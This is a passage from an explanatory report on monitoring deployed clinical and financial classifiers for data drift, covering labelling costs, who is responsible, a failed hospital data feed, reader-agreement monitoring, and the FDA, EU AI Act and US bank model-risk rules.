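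Dolin and colleagues propose a similar routine in which staff test for a shift in the data, then for a loss of performance, then look for the affected subgroups, collect labels and recalibrate. Their test for concept shift also needs labels, so a hospital should start collecting them before an input alarm goes off.

### Who decides, and at what cost

The hours in this table are assumptions for the example hospital. Luis and colleagues tested a monitoring platform in two British hospital trusts but left measuring costs and staffing to future studies.

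| Step | Who decides | New labels | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List plausible changes | Clinicians, laboratory staff, data engineers | None | 20 hours |
| Simulate them | Analyst, with clinicians judging the ranges | None | 80 hours |
| Choose relations to watch and set alarms | Patient-safety committee | None | 10 hours |
| Collect early labels | Specialist | 5 a day | 75 minutes a day |
| Attribute a confirmed drop | Analyst, with the staff who run the suspected process | None beyond the daily sample | 40 hours |
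| Repair, retrain or withdraw | Clinical lead | About 180 flagged patients to check a retrained model | Depends on the remedy |

At 15 minutes each, the specialist's reviews take about 456 hours a year, far more than all the planning. The hospital could halve that time by sampling half as many patients, but collecting the same evidence would take twice as long.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the hospital buys its classifier. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking drift and system stability, and hospitals for checking that the tool is safe in clinical work. But the hospital has the diagnoses and knows about new testing policies, while the developer may have neither kind of information. The same paper warns that separate data stores can limit monitoring across organisations. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring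 AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, advises checking a tool's accuracy on the local population before use and watching for drift afterwards.

### Repair, retrain or withdraw

Suppose the alarm goes off when 46% of patients have an order and 38% of the results are positive. The analyst confirms from the early labels that clinicians now test 40% of healthy patients, and calculates that restoring the old testing rate would return precision to 78%, while recalibrating the instrument would not help. Clinicians then confirm and explain the change.

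If the extra tests came from a mistake, such as a faulty default in the ordering software, the hospital can correct it and keep the classifier. If they follow a new guideline, the old testing rate will not come back, so the classifier needs retraining. It would help to record whether a clinician ordered each test as a routine screen or because of symptoms, since the two kinds of order carry different information about the disease. Until the retrained version is ready, the clinical lead has to decide whether flags with a precision of 64% are better than none.

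The new version can first run silently alongside the old one. Solozobov describes such "shadow deployment" as standard practice at large payment processors. The silent model does not influence treatment, but the old model's flags still do, so the hospital must correct for their effect when it compares the two models.

### Loans and payments

A lender can use the same routine, except that no specialist can determine today whether a borrower will default within a year. The lender can instead compare borrowers' early missed payments with those of earlier borrowers at the same stage. This assumes that early missed payments predict default as well as they used to, which may not hold in a recession or after the lender introduces payment holidays.

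Declined applicants are also a problem because they never produce a label. A lender could approve a small random sample of them, but if 100 such borrowers each have a 20% risk of default, about 20 will default. The lender would lose money, and some borrowers could be left with debts they can't repay.

For card fraud, a bank can get labels within days by asking customers about a random sample of recent payments. But if 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, 500 enquiries will find only about 18 cases of fraud, too few to measure recall precisely. The bank can find more by sampling suspicious payments more heavily and then weighting the results to represent all payments. It should still ask about some payments that look ordinary, because some fraud may be disguised.

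### A failed data feed at a cancer hospital

George, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, describe a failure at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Their model estimated whether a cancer patient would visit an emergency department within 30 days. They ran it on live records for 77 days in 2022 without showing clinicians the results, and it made predictions for 7,174 patients.

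The team tracked "leading" indicators that were available immediately, such as the number of predictions, the average predicted risk and the PSI of each input. "Lagging" indicators, such as the AUROC, could be calculated only once the outcomes were known. During two weeks in May, the number of predictions and the average risk fell sharply while the PSI rose. The team found that the feed from the hospital's record system had failed, leaving the model with incomplete data.

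The risk estimates were probably lower because the software set every input derived from a missing value to zero. If the model had been in clinical use, patients who needed help might have looked safe. George and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the fault from performance scores alone. A stress test that blanked out parts of old records could have shown the effect in advance, but not when the feed would fail.

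The team's rules called for an alert if the AUROC fell by 0.10, overall or in any demographic or cancer group, and for an investigation if a breach lasted two weeks. The overall AUROC fell from 0.80 in testing to 0.76 in the live period. For Hispanic patients, it fell from 0.81 to 0.71 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.76), which is at the alert limit. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that performance was equivalent across demographic groups.

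A second rule required each group's AUROC to be at least 80% of every other group's. This is lenient, because a group at 0.64 would pass if the best group's AUROC were 0.80.

### Watching the readers as well as the software

The 2026 study by Luis and colleagues processed 898 chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other, and results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. The X-rays came from past records, so the study shows that the platform can run inside a hospital but not how staff would respond to its alarms. At the one trust with usable data, the charts of two vendors' predictions raised four alarms. The team ran a separate chart for each finding in each direction, and each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. They did not correct for the number of charts, so 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average.

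They also monitored whether readers agreed with the software. Four readers at each trust reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first trust, where experienced radiographers had time set aside for the task. At the second, where junior radiologists did the task around their clinical work, agreement rose from about 70% to about 83% according to the fitted model. The readers may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Without true diagnoses, the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. No single reader's results crossed the control limits.

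If the hospital monitors performance using radiologists' reports as labels, the software will appear more accurate as radiologists accept its answers more readily. Labels from specialists who have not seen those answers would avoid this problem.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

The claim that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a surveillance plan almost certainly comes from Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*. They read the public approval documents of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance for 62 (9.0%).

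This is narrower than the usual wording of the claim. A manufacturer could have a monitoring plan that the public document does not mention, or monitor its device without running a prospective study. The figure therefore shows how little the public can learn about monitoring and may understate how much takes place.

Records of harm give an incomplete picture of how deployed devices perform. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of devices cleared by July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's adverse-event database has much missing or inaccurate information and does not cover risks from unrepresentative training data. A gradual loss of accuracy may also produce no single event that someone would report.

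### What the rules require

The main US and EU rules for medical devices and lending call for testing, monitoring and documentation. None of them requires a causal stress test, and they leave the choice of method largely to the manufacturer or bank.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a medical device manufacturer seek approval for future updates in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one. If the example hospital's classifier were a commercial product, such a plan could let its maker retrain it after a testing policy change.

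These plans are optional, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* calls the recommendations nonbinding. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported such a plan.

In a separate draft from January 2025, the FDA advises that manufacturers should generally have a plan to detect and respond to changes in performance after release, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. MedTech Dive reports that the agency intends to publish a final version, and an FDA agenda puts it on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

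The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes two kinds of AI as high-risk: systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Systems that continue to learn after release must be designed to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into their future inputs. Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse performance data under a written monitoring plan.

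Under the original act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for credit scoring and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the amended text for the dates in force. Solozobov points out that monitoring duties of this kind assume access to outcomes that may not exist yet.

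US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and checking whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. If performance moves outside the bank's limits, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors.

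The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In November 2026 one of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence". Newsroom America describes the framework as a resource for examiners that sets no new expectations for banks.

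Causal stress tests would fit the Federal Reserve guidance, although it does not mention them. The guidance suggests that developers compare alternative assumptions and recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. A bank could ask such experts to approve the list of simulated changes and the developers' decisions to leave others out as implausible.
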